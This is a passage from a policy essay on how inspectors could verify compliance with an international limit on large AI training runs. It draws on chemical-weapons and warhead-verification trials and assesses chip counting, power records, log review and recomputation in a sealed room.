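Admitting a single inspector would limit how many people see a secret. For code and logs, that inspector could act as a human information barrier, reading the files and telling the rest of the team only whether they show a banned run. But an inspector who knows enough about large training runs to judge the files would also be able to understand the company's best ideas, and the rest of the team couldn't check the verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI systems might one day review sensitive information without revealing it, if their abilities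 and safety develop favourably. Both sides would then have to trust a program far more complicated than AMDIS.

### Replacing "not related to chemical weapons"

At a pesticide plant, an exemption for anything "not related to chemical weapons" separates secrets from evidence fairly well. In a data center, an exemption for anything "not related to AI" would protect almost nothing, because the weights, the code and the customers' traffic all relate to AI. Exempting anything "not related to prohibited training" would be circular, because the host would cover its weights on the grounds that they came from a permitted run, and the inspectors would say they couldn't check that without examining the weights.

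An AI agreement could avoid this argument by regulating what the inspectors learn instead of what they see. The host could keep everything secret except the answers to a short list of questions. In return, it would have to let an agreed method work out those answers from the protected data, even if they revealed a breach. The list might contain four questions:

- Does the site hold more AI chips than its government has declared?
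- During the alleged period, did the chips there perform more than 10^24 FLOP of training for any one model?
- Do the records account for enough chip time to rule out such a run?
- Has the host kept all the records that the agreement requires?

If each of four questions can be answered only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", there are 81 possible sets of answers, which amounts to less than seven bits of information. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so no one could reconstruct any useful part of it from the answers.

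A few bits can still reveal a lot. If the inspectors could change the FLOP limit and ask again, ten yes-or-no answers would place a secret but permitted run in one of 1,024 size ranges. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions and limits before anyone made an accusation. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* calls for similar advance agreement on what the instrument measures, for how long, and which statistical tests it applies.

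*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* requires a system that checks warheads to accept real ones, reject fakes and reveal nothing secret. An equivalent system for AI would clear innocent operators, catch banned runs and protect the weights. Giving inspectors only a short list of answers does much to protect the weights. Catching banned runs is harder, because a finished model carries no reliable mark of how much computation went into it, whereas sarin has the same chemical signature no matter who made it. Inspectors therefore have to rely largely on records, which the host normally supplies. If the host supplies false logs, even a perfect information barrier will give the wrong answer.

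Warhead verification has a similar problem, because its comparisons are only as good as the reference warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* suggests that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. The closest equivalent for AI would be the daily hashes of scheduling records, which the inspectorate would hold before anyone made an accusation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining challenge inspections with data reported by the chips themselves and usage logs from cloud companies. At the undeclared cluster, inspectors could probably answer only the question about the number of chips.

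The list would also need updates, as the chemical database does every year. For example, an operator might train part of a model at one site and finish it at another so that neither site exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The second question wouldn't cover this, so the parties would need to add one about models that arrive partly trained. If new questions required the same consensus that Scher and colleagues propose for inspections, either the United States or China could block any question it didn't want to answer.

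## Trials of managed access at sensitive sites

There has been no real challenge inspection to study, so the best evidence on managed access comes from practice inspections. According to Tucker, at least eight countries had held them by 2002, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, and OPCW staff took part in some. The trials most relevant to AI took place at sites whose secrets the host had to protect.

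### British nuclear sites

In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that, as far as Britain knew, it was the first country to try out challenge inspections (Hansard 1989). In November 1990 another minister reported that Britain had completed six trial inspections in two years, all at government sites (Hansard 1990). One site stored nuclear weapons, and another designed and built parts for them. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes the trials at these two sites. Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

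The early trials went badly. Inspectors had to argue for every bit of access, and when they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more access. The British invented random selective access to avoid these disputes.

At the weapons store, an air force station, the host let the inspectors pick 20 percent of the bunkers in a high-security area. The inspectors waited while staff covered the sensitive parts of whatever was inside, which in some bunkers was nuclear weapons. To prevent cheating, someone checked that the staff carried nothing out. The inspectors saw that weapons were there, but not how many the station held. They had no portable equipment that could show the weapons' payloads weren't chemical.

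At the other site, the host divided its most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them, or eight. In each chosen zone, staff covered only equipment they considered too small to hide anything the treaty banned. They divided some very sensitive zones further and let the inspectors choose among the parts. The team included a nuclear scientist but, according to Cooper, still couldn't work out the building's purpose or what materials it handled.

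This is encouraging for an AI company, because the people inspecting its data centers would also need to be experts. But Cooper worked for the host government, and he doesn't explain how anyone checked what the inspectors had worked out. He also doesn't say how long either inspection lasted or report a formal finding. In July 1990, the British government submitted a 25-page analysis of all six trials, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, to the Geneva talks.

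Cooper overstates the result in claiming that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. Inspectors who chose eight of 40 zones at random would have missed weapons hidden in one zone 80 percent of the time, in two zones 64 percent of the time, and in five zones 31 percent of the time. A 20 percent risk of exposure might deter a cautious government, but an inspection that misses weapons 80 percent of the time can't show that a building has none. The method would work much better on the example cluster, where a banned run would fill far more than one fortieth of the chip-hours and inspectors could check many more than eight chip-hours.

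A wait like the one outside the bunkers would be riskier at a data center. Staff who went in to cover the screens could delete logs without carrying anything out, so searching them at the door would not detect it. The host would have to make a sealed copy of its records before anyone went in to cover equipment.

Cooper also advises hosts to decide in advance the minimum they must hide at each site. They can then make a restrictive first offer and relax it gradually if the inspectors aren't satisfied. An AI company might start by offering the times and sizes of its jobs, then add power readings for individual servers, and stop before anyone could read the weights. He thinks hosts most easily overlook the need to control what their staff say. This may matter more in AI than it did at the nuclear sites, since an engineer could give away a valuable training method in one careless answer.

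### What other governments learned

Other countries soon held trials. A chronology printed with Cooper's article records that France inspected one of its army ammunition depots over two days in June 1990. France described the depot as not particularly sensitive and concluded that it needed more trials. According to the catalogue in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, Britain and Germany reported on two joint inspections in February 1991, and Britain reported on trials at civil chemical plants that June.

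The United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed in August 1990 to hold two joint trial inspections. The United States also practised at its own military sites. According to Tucker, the opening briefings there were among the worst in any exercise, because the hosts tended to tell the inspectors as little as possible. His proceedings don't name the sites or give the length or result of any American trial, so readers can't tell from them whether withholding information protected anything.

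British officials drew the opposite lesson from their trials. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop in 2002 that a host can offer some kind of access to any building, however sensitive. He recommended answering questions freely wherever there was no real secret, because openness earns the inspectors' trust. But when staff seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

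In one British trial, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence and a list of things to find out. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding essential information. Limiting in advance what the observer could learn would probably have prevented the dispute.

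### Exercises with the OPCW

Most of the OPCW's early exercises were at military sites. In June 1999, for example, inspectors and observers from the OPCW and several countries took part in a mock inspection of a British defence facility. The minister who reported it in Hansard (1999) called it the latest in a series of successful exercises, but this was the host government's judgement of its own performance.

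At a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. Inspectors of an American or Chinese cluster would also need to understand engineers' jargon and log files with comments in another language.

The OPCW's *Report on Challenge Inspection Exercise* (2007) describes in detail an exercise at a chemical plant in Delft, the Netherlands. The fictional request alleged that people there had made BZ, an incapacitating chemical, sold some of it and spilled some. The OPCW sent 26 people and two tons of equipment. The team inspected 34 buildings and areas in about 68 hours. They also read records of reactor use, waste and medical treatment, and questioned people who would have known about a spill.

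The team tested four samples, one of which combined wipes from 10 of the 27 reactors in the suspect building. The instrument detected no chemicals from the OPCW's database. The inspectors concluded that they had no facts to support the allegations and handed over their report on the fifth day.

The Delft exercise showed that the OPCW could organise a large team and produce a finding quickly, but the host made the inspection easy. It accepted the requested perimeter and let the chemists see all the sample data. It also gave the inspectors a tour on the day they arrived, although the treaty allows a host to make them wait 108 hours. The OPCW's account mentions no covered equipment, closed rooms or leaked secrets, so we can learn little about managed access from the exercise. The account also leaves out whether the organisers had planted any evidence of BZ, and if they hadn't, the clean result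 was correct but easy to reach.

The evaluators noticed that the inspectors were best at the tasks they practised often. They were weaker at watching the perimeter, which they did only during office hours. The evaluators recommended more training and a round-the-clock exercise. An AI inspectorate should expect the same pattern, and staff who spend most of their time counting chips at declared sites may be slow to notice a forged scheduling log.

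More recently, the OPCW has concentrated on training individuals. Its list for the year to July 2025 includes a course in which 18 inspectors role-played difficult negotiations, but no practice inspection at a sensitive site. OPCW staff told member states that they still needed more places to hold exercises.

### The workshop of May 2002

Tucker's workshop brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington for three days. They discussed a prewritten scenario rather than visiting a site. The scenario was set in a fictional country, at a chemical complex with about 50 buildings on 700 acres. Most earlier trials had used teams of about ten inspectors, and the organisers wanted to see what would go wrong with 30.

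In the scenario, the host hinders the inspection without openly refusing to cooperate. It uses the full 108 hours before giving access, then sends nearly all the workers home, supposedly to help the inspectors. This leaves hardly anyone to interview, and the inspectors wait outside several buildings while someone looks for the keys. At a research laboratory that does confidential government work, the host lets the inspectors into five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader spots what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the host refuses because nobody drew those room numbers.

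The host also refuses to let the team sample some drums of what seems to be chemical waste, and offers water from the waste-treatment plant instead. The instrument, set to hide business secrets, detects nothing. After 84 hours the inspectors have had some access to every building but still have unanswered questions. The host declares itself innocent and demands compensation.

The organisers wrote this ending themselves, so it can't show how often an inspection would fail. The discussion is more useful. Several experts thought the inspectors should never have accepted a blind draw at the laboratory. Random selection works best when the rooms look alike and have the same purpose, as storage bunkers do. These experts would have walked the corridors with every door open and then chosen five rooms to examine in detail.

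An AI inspection could use this idea too. One hour on one chip looks much like another, so the chips suit random sampling, but the machines that store logs and checkpoints are different and far fewer. Inspectors should first see a list of every machine and what it does. They could then examine all of those storage machines and sample only the chips at random.

The experts were also unhappy with the software that hides confidential information when chemical samples are analyzed. It had five settings, and the strictest reported only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals was present. At that setting, the chemist couldn't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine was working. The experts suggested that inspectors offer to do the whole analysis in front of the host instead. That wouldn't protect an AI company, because an inspector who read its code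 could remember it even if staff were watching.

Computer evidence got little attention. The OPCW didn't recruit forensic computing experts, and the host could limit access to its electronic records. Chemists could manage without such experts, even though they could test only five to seven samples per inspection. A team inspecting an AI cluster would rely mainly on forensic computing experts.

### Trusting the detector

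Britain and Norway dealt more directly with the problem of trusting a machine in their exercises on dismantling nuclear warheads. Their joint paper for the 2010 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009. One aim was to work out how a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could take part in verification. The two governments designed the scenarios so that participants could practise without any risk of spreading weapon secrets.

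The detector in these exercises gave only a yes or a no, and the inspectors had to decide whether to trust equipment that the host had handled. The last party to handle such a machine has the best chance to tamper with it. Inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to give a yes for any object, and the host may fear that it secretly records the warhead's design.

One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the others apart. With ten machines, a host that rigs two or more will be caught, as long as the inspectors can recognise tampering, because they will open at least one of the rigged machines. A host that rigs only one has a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will choose it for the measurement and miss the tampering. The host must not touch the chosen machine unsupervised after the draw. The inspectors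 should also test it on objects for which they already know the correct answer, which would address the chemists' complaint that a machine showing only yes or no might be broken.

The same procedure could work for a computer that reads an AI company's logs and reports only whether they contain a banned run. The inspectors would first test it on made-up logs, some containing a banned run. They would find it harder to be sure of recognising tampering, though, because a few altered lines of software are easier to hide than an extra part in a detector.

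### Why an honest host is a weak test

The trials show that governments can let foreigners into very secret sites and agree with them on what to cover. They provide much less evidence about hosts that are violating the convention. Britain's stated aims, recorded in Hansard, were to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security and to draw lessons for the negotiations, and did not include catching a violator. Neither Cooper nor the OPCW describes a trial in which the host had something illegal to hide and tried hard to hide it.

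The experts in Washington thought a guilty government would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical shells, because a refusal would do it less political harm than the discovery. If so, full access would be quite good evidence of innocence. That reasoning is weaker for AI. A government that has moved the model weights and wiped the disks can cooperate as fully as an innocent one, so inspectors would learn little from its cooperation.

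### A trial on the example cluster

A trial for AI would therefore need to include hosts that sometimes cheat and be cheap enough to repeat. Shih and colleagues have called for more testing of ways for the United States and China to check each other, and a trial on a scaled-down version of the example cluster would be one way to start.

A trial could use 13 servers with a total of 104 chips and lower the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips perform about 4.1 × 10^16 operations a second, so the smallest banned run would take nearly seven hours. If the allegation covers 36 hours, the run would fill about 19 percent of that time, the same share as in the full-size example. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the computing for one trial would cost about $7,500.

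Before each trial, an organiser tosses a coin to decide whether the host team carries out a banned run. The inspectors, who don't know the result, must report that a banned run took place, that none did, or that they can't tell. The host team earns a bonus whenever the inspectors report that none did. This gives a guilty team a reason to forge logs, disguise the run as customer traffic, or do anything else a real violator might try, and an innocent team a reason to find good ways to prove its innocence.

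The organisers would then count missed runs and false accusations. They should count "can't tell" answers separately, because a method that makes no mistakes but leaves half the innocent hosts under suspicion wouldn't settle many disputes.

Measuring how often inspectors miss a banned run would take a fair number of trials. If they caught it in all of six trials, their true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty successes in thirty trials would lower that limit to about 10 percent. Thirty trials with guilty hosts and about as many with innocent ones would cost around $450,000 in computing, plus wages for everyone involved. The same arithmetic applies to leaks, so six British trials could not have proved that managed access is safe, even if nothing leaked in any of them.

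To measure leaks without putting a real company's secrets at risk, the organisers could take a model whose weights are already public and make private changes to it. They might change its architecture, add an unusual training method, and invent a list of customers. After each inspection, a separate team would question the inspectors, read their notes, and search their equipment for copied weights, then try to answer 20 questions about the private changes. A control group of experts who had never entered the building would guess the answers to the same questions. If the control group averaged five correct answers and the team got 12, the inspection had leaked confidential information.

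At least some of the inspectors should have experience training large models. The organisers could compare them with less experienced inspectors to see whether they catch more forged logs and how much more sensitive information leaks to them.

Trials could also test individual rules by changing one at a time. For example, hosts could send the inspectorate daily hashes of their scheduling records in only half the trials. If inspectors caught 28 of 30 guilty hosts with the hashes and 15 of 30 without them, governments would have a good argument for requiring the hashes. Similar comparisons could show whether noticeably more evidence remains after 39 hours' notice than after 120, or whether an observer at the perimeter makes hosts less cooperative.

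The undeclared military cluster needs a different setup. The organisers could put the 13 servers among racks of ordinary computers on a large site and let the host move the servers after receiving notice of the inspection. The inspectors would have to find the AI chips without learning what the other computers did. This search would be too easy to organise in a small trial, so at least one exercise should use a real base and a team as large as the one at Delft.

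Even then, the results would probably overstate how well inspectors would do against a government, because the host team would have only a few weeks and a cash bonus, not years to prepare and the help of an intelligence service. If the team could regularly fool the inspectors, a government surely could.

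## What inspectors could establish without seeing the weights

A trial inspection of an AI cluster can only test existing methods, which range from counting the chips to rerunning samples of the cluster's work in a sealed room.

The accuser still alleges that a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP took place at the declared commercial cluster in the first 15 days of March. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues) divides the problem at a known cluster into two parts. Inspectors must check that the declared work happened as described, and that the chips ran no other large job. A guilty operator would declare only lawful work, so inspectors would mostly check whether its account of how the chips were used over that period leaves room for a banned run.

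The table starts with the least intrusive check. Recomputation, in the last row, means rerunning part of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it exposes | Readiness | Works on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | A view of racks and labels | Number and type of chips | Computing capacity | Usable now | Yes |
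| Inspecting cables | A view of cables and switches | Which servers can work on one job | Network design | Usable now | Yes, but shows only the current layout |
| Comparing power records | Meter readings and declared use | How busy the site was | The rhythm of the business | Rough estimates now | Utility records yes, detailed sensors no |
| Interviewing staff | Answers to agreed questions | Matching or conflicting accounts | Anything staff let slip | Usable now, reliability unclear | Yes |
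| Examining logs | Job and billing records | A claimed use for each chip-hour | Customers and job sizes | Usable now | Yes, but needs earlier hashes to be trustworthy |
| Analysing network traffic | Recorded traffic and its hashes | Whether samples fit the declared work | Only the verdict, if the sealed room is secure | Parts exist, whole system untested | No |
| Recomputation | Weights, code, inputs and recorded results | Match or mismatch | Only the verdict, if the sealed room is secure | Promising for inference, less so for training | Only in part |

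### Chips and cables

Governments could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At two minutes a server, one pair of inspectors would need about 42 hours to check all 1,250 servers, half the 84 hours the Convention allows. Serial numbers would help them catch an operator who sent 100 new servers to a secret site and replaced them with old ones, leaving the total unchanged.

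The chip count also sets an upper limit on what the site could have computed. Fewer than about 390 H100s could not reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days, even at their faster 8-bit speed, so the count alone could rule out a computation of that size at a small cluster. It can't rule one out at the example cluster, which has 10,000 H100s.

Inspectors can see from the cables which chips can work together. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly exchange gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights. Chips that answer users mostly send out text, which takes far less network capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests splitting a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside.

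If the example cluster had this layout, one group running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 229 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. In 15 days it could complete less than 7 percent of a banned run. The layout would therefore be strong, though not conclusive, evidence in the operator's favor, and inspectors could confirm it without reading any code.

However, inspectors who look at the cables on arrival cannot be sure how the building was wired in March, because the operator could have rewired it since. The slow connections would therefore need seals or cameras from the start. Researchers are also getting better at training models across distant groups of chips, which could make today's speed limits too high.

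### Power records

If the site buys its electricity from an outside supplier, inspectors can ask for the supplier's records for March, which the operator would find hard to alter. A banned run that drew the full 10 megawatts for 70 hours would use about 700 megawatt-hours. A site that used much less than that over the 15 days probably didn't host it. But a busy commercial cluster might use up to 3,600 megawatt-hours in the same period, and the records wouldn't show what the electricity was for.

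More detailed readings can help distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classification software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their training. No published study gives a false alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

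Baker and colleagues would use power sensors to check the operator's account of what its chips did. Inspectors would estimate how much energy and time the declared work should have taken and compare that with the readings. If the chips used too much power, or the declared work seems to have taken longer than it should, part of the cluster may have been doing something else. A sensor on each chip would give the smallest errors, while one on each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

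They think this method suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. In the example, a banned run takes about 19 percent of the cluster's capacity over 15 days, which even a rough method might detect. Spread over a year, the same run takes 0.8 percent, which would probably fall within the measurement error.

### Staff and logs

Interviews need no new technology. Inspectors could ask each engineer the same narrow questions about what the data center ran in a given month and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve many people who might disclose what they know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

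A run just over 10^24 FLOP is much easier to keep secret. A handful of trusted engineers with working code could probably manage it, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number further. Whistleblower programmes could reach people whom inspectors wouldn't think to interview, such as maintenance staff. But employees need to know in advance that they can report safely, so a programme that starts on the day of the inspection will probably come too late.

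Logs would show how the operator claims the chips were used. Cloud companies already record which type of chip each customer used, and for how long, for billing. Inspectors could check some entries against the customers' own accounts. For example, if a log lists 400,000 chip-hours sold to a bank, they could check that the bank paid for them. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for claims that make no business sense, such as an AI company using $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

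No outside customer can confirm the company's internal work, so a banned run would be easiest to hide there. The chips offer inspectors some help. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an H100 already has counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults rather than to resist tampering. Tamper-resistant meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

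### What network traffic can show

The fingerprinting device described earlier records hashes of everything that crosses the cluster's outer boundary. These records can help reveal training, which needs little contact with the outside. If a cluster drew full power for 70 hours but sent almost nothing to customers, the operator would need to explain why. The operator could imitate customer traffic by sending out meaningless data, but recomputation should expose this.

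Recording training would require the deeper taps mentioned earlier. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an inference cluster can be divided into units of a few hundred chips, with a tap on the connection that carries requests in and answers out. But training may spread across the whole cluster, and the taps would then have to cover the much faster links on which chips exchange gradients and save checkpoints, probably by recording random samples. Researchers are still studying whether simple optical splitters can handle those speeds.

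Cankaya also describes a way to check what is in a machine's memory. The inspectorate asks for random pieces of data that the operator claims to hold there and times the replies, because fetching data from elsewhere takes longer. It can also fill the memory with random numbers and test that they are all present, which leaves no room for a hidden model. This takes tens of minutes for a group's working memory, but hours for its disks. Filling the memory at the start of a challenge inspection would be a serious mistake, because it would erase any evidence still there.

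### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation gives inspectors their best chance of checking the operator's account without reading its secrets. Cankaya would put the equipment in a sealed room inside the data center, so that the weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It would work like this:

1. During normal operation, the operator stores the inputs and results of its jobs. The inspectorate receives only hashes. For training, the records would include checkpoints, the code, and the data in the order the chips processed it.
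2. The inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the room through a one-way link.
3. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the software versions and settings needed to repeat the work. If the data are missing or don't match their hashes, the operator fails.
4. A small, simple controller passes the inputs to powerful AI chips in the room, but keeps the recorded result from them. If someone has tampered with the chips, they still can't just copy the expected answer.
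5. The chips do the work again, and the controller compares the new result with the recorded one.
6. At least three separate systems do all this in parallel. One belongs to the operator's side, one to the inspectorate's and one to a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree, and normally it just lists the hashes that passed.

The systems check a training job by starting from one checkpoint, repeating the training steps on the same data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. They check inference by rerunning a customer's request and comparing the answer with the original.

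With three systems, each side has to trust only its own, which avoids the need for a single machine that both sides trust. Cankaya considers such a machine close to impossible between rival powers, partly because three decades of research on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties have produced only extremely simple devices. The operator must still let a rival's computer handle its weights, so it would get a copy of everything that leaves the room and control the equipment that sends it. A machine rigged to disagree with the others could still leak one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to allow.

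A mismatch doesn't prove that the operator lied, since the equipment may have failed or someone may have recorded a setting incorrectly. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how they would investigate one, but leaves the details open.

### Why an honest result may not match

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

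An AI chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version, and the number of requests being processed together (the batch size), and a different order can change the result slightly. A language model chooses its answer one token at a time, so a tiny difference that changes one token can change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times, always taking its most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

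Small discrepancies are a bigger problem in training, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can accumulate over a repeated run until the model has different weights. Inspectors should therefore repeat short stretches between checkpoints instead of the whole run.

### Setting the tolerance

One solution is to require only that recomputed numbers be close to the recorded ones. For training, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines this test with a stricter one for the stored data, which must match their hashes exactly because nobody has a legitimate reason to change them.

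Karvonen and colleagues show how to decide whether inference results are close enough to a reference calculation. The inspectorate first runs the model honestly on trusted hardware, using every type of chip and setup the parties consider acceptable. It scores how far the results differ from its own reference calculation, averages the scores over many tokens, and sets a limit that honest results rarely exceed. It then flags any operator whose average score is over the limit.

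The method works much better if both sides use the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it generates text. More than 98 percent of tokens then match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. In tests, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a model had been replaced with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. This matters for the example because an operator could serve customers with a compressed model and use the chip time it saved for a banned run.

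The more variation inspectors tolerate in a model's results, the more room an operator has to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest results from two types of chip running the same model, the range of normal variation grew, and a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words was harder to detect. An AI agreement could narrow that range by requiring operators to declare which type of chip ran each job.

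The parties also need to fix the limit before they see any results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording both the limit and the method for measuring the difference when the operator commits to its records. Otherwise, the operator could ask for a looser limit after failing, or the accuser could ask for a stricter one after the operator passes.

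### Getting an exact match

Inspectors may not need tolerances at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of models on NVIDIA chips and found that repeated runs under the same conditions gave results identical to the last bit. The exceptions were models whose software added the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, which is now rare in inference.

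To repeat a calculation exactly, the inspectorate needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model between chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Usually only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one extra number per step.

The inspectorate doesn't need the same type of chip as the data center to repeat its computations. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding decision of an NVIDIA chip. In a test on one part of a small language model, the program's results matched the real chip's in all 71 million places checked. Repeating 3,200 typical requests to a much larger model would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 could do in under three hours at 40 percent of its rated speed. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do it in a day, but that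 at least 30 would be needed if they also had to imitate the rounding.

These results cover only inference on NVIDIA chips. Training uses additional calculations that are more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose more predictable software and some already do. In a commercial cluster that mainly serves customers, inspectors could still verify most of the declared work by recomputing it exactly, and would need tolerances only for the small amount of permitted training.

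### Sixty servers out of 1,250

Suppose that every server has a sealed recorder, and that 5 percent of the 1,250 servers, or about 62, did banned work in the period under investigation. The inspectors choose 60 servers at random and recompute enough of each one's records to tell whether its declared work is genuine. The chance that a single choice misses the banned work is 0.95, so the chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the servers that did banned work. The true figure is nearly 96 percent, because they don't examine any server twice.

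Inspectors would need to sample only about 60 servers even in a cluster of 125,000, because the sample size depends on the share of servers involved in a violation. This makes sampling very attractive for large sites.

One condition for this result is that nobody changed the evidence beforehand. If the operator has replaced the records on the servers used for the violation with convincing false ones, the inspectors could examine all 1,250 servers and find nothing. Choosing servers at random doesn't help much either without earlier recordings, because the chips themselves look alike.

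The other condition is that each examination is conclusive. If an examination detects a non-compliant server only half the time, the chance of success falls from 95 to 78 percent. If 1 percent of compliant servers wrongly fail, an innocent operator has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure among the 60. Reducing this false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would lower that chance to about 6 percent, and the inspectors could re-examine any server that failed.

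The 5 percent figure also sets a fairly hard test for the inspectors. Five percent of the example cluster is 500 chips, which would take more than eight weeks to complete a banned run at 40 percent of their rated speed. To finish within the 15 days covered by the allegation, the operator would have to use about 244 servers, and the inspectors would need to examine only 14 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding one used in the run. If the allegation included no date and the inspectors had to search a whole year, the run would fill 0.8 percent of the cluster's chip-hours, and the inspectors would need about 375 conclusive checks of randomly chosen chip-hours.

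### Accounting for the missing hours

An operator can cheat without forging any answers by exaggerating how long its real work took. Suppose its chips needed 81 percent of the 15 days to serve its customers, but it declares that they needed all 15, an exaggeration of only about 24 percent. Every answer would pass recomputation, and the remaining 19 percent of the time would be enough for a banned run.

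Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how fast the declared work could have gone. Baker and colleagues say this needs more research, as does detecting code and data designed to pass recomputation without doing the original work. Power sensors would help, because chips that really took longer than necessary should show a different pattern of power use.

An operator can often serve customers more efficiently by processing more requests at once, so it could report small batches, run large ones, and use the time saved for something else. Cankaya found that changing the batch size usually changes the rounding errors, and therefore the last digits of the result, so an exact recomputation could expose the false report.

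Software that gives the same result for every batch size makes it harder to smuggle out data in small deviations in the results, but it also removes the evidence of the real batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size. If the inspectorate records the batch sizes and recomputes the results exactly, smuggling should also become difficult.

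### How much depends on earlier installation

If inspectors arrive at a declared cluster with no monitoring equipment already in place, they can count the chips, look at the current cabling, get electricity records, interview staff and read whatever logs the operator offers. They could establish that the site was capable of a banned run and perhaps find contradictions in the operator's account. They probably couldn't rule out a run that used 19 percent of the cluster's time.

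Inspectors could recompute some of the operator's stored work, but without hashes recorded earlier they couldn't tell when or where it originally ran. The operator might present genuine work from another site. It could also generate new work to fill the gap left by a 70-hour run. It would have only 39 hours to do this if it waited until it heard about the inspection, but weeks if it began on the day the run ended.

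Recorders and sensors installed earlier would let inspectors check the operator's account against evidence from March. At a declared site, this equipment is more useful than a faster inspection.

### How ready the methods are

The published assessments agree that states can't yet do all this reliably. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on computation in data centers are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many small sites and militaries use AI for secret work. One of their schemes would install simple verification hardware in data centers and send data to a separate center that both sides have checked. Cankaya's sealed room would avoid sending secrets off-site, but each data center would need its own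 room and guards.

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verifying an agreement. They describe six largely independent ways to do it: security features in chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. But they expect that parties could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their 2025 working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

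Their proposals are also designed for bigger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, four times as many as the banned run in the example. A method that works at that scale might miss a run just above 10^24 FLOP, so an agreement with such a low limit would need more precise equipment or more samples.

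*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods it examined needed years of research. It argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. That seems right for counting chips and guarding doors. Physical access is less helpful for finding out what a chip computed, because an inspector would also need access to the code and weights.

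Cankaya, who works at the same institute, wants a system that engineers could build mostly from existing parts and install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost. These are design goals for a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya says the analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped and asks security experts to find mistakes. The trial on 13 servers proposed earlier would be a good way to find some.

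### The undeclared cluster

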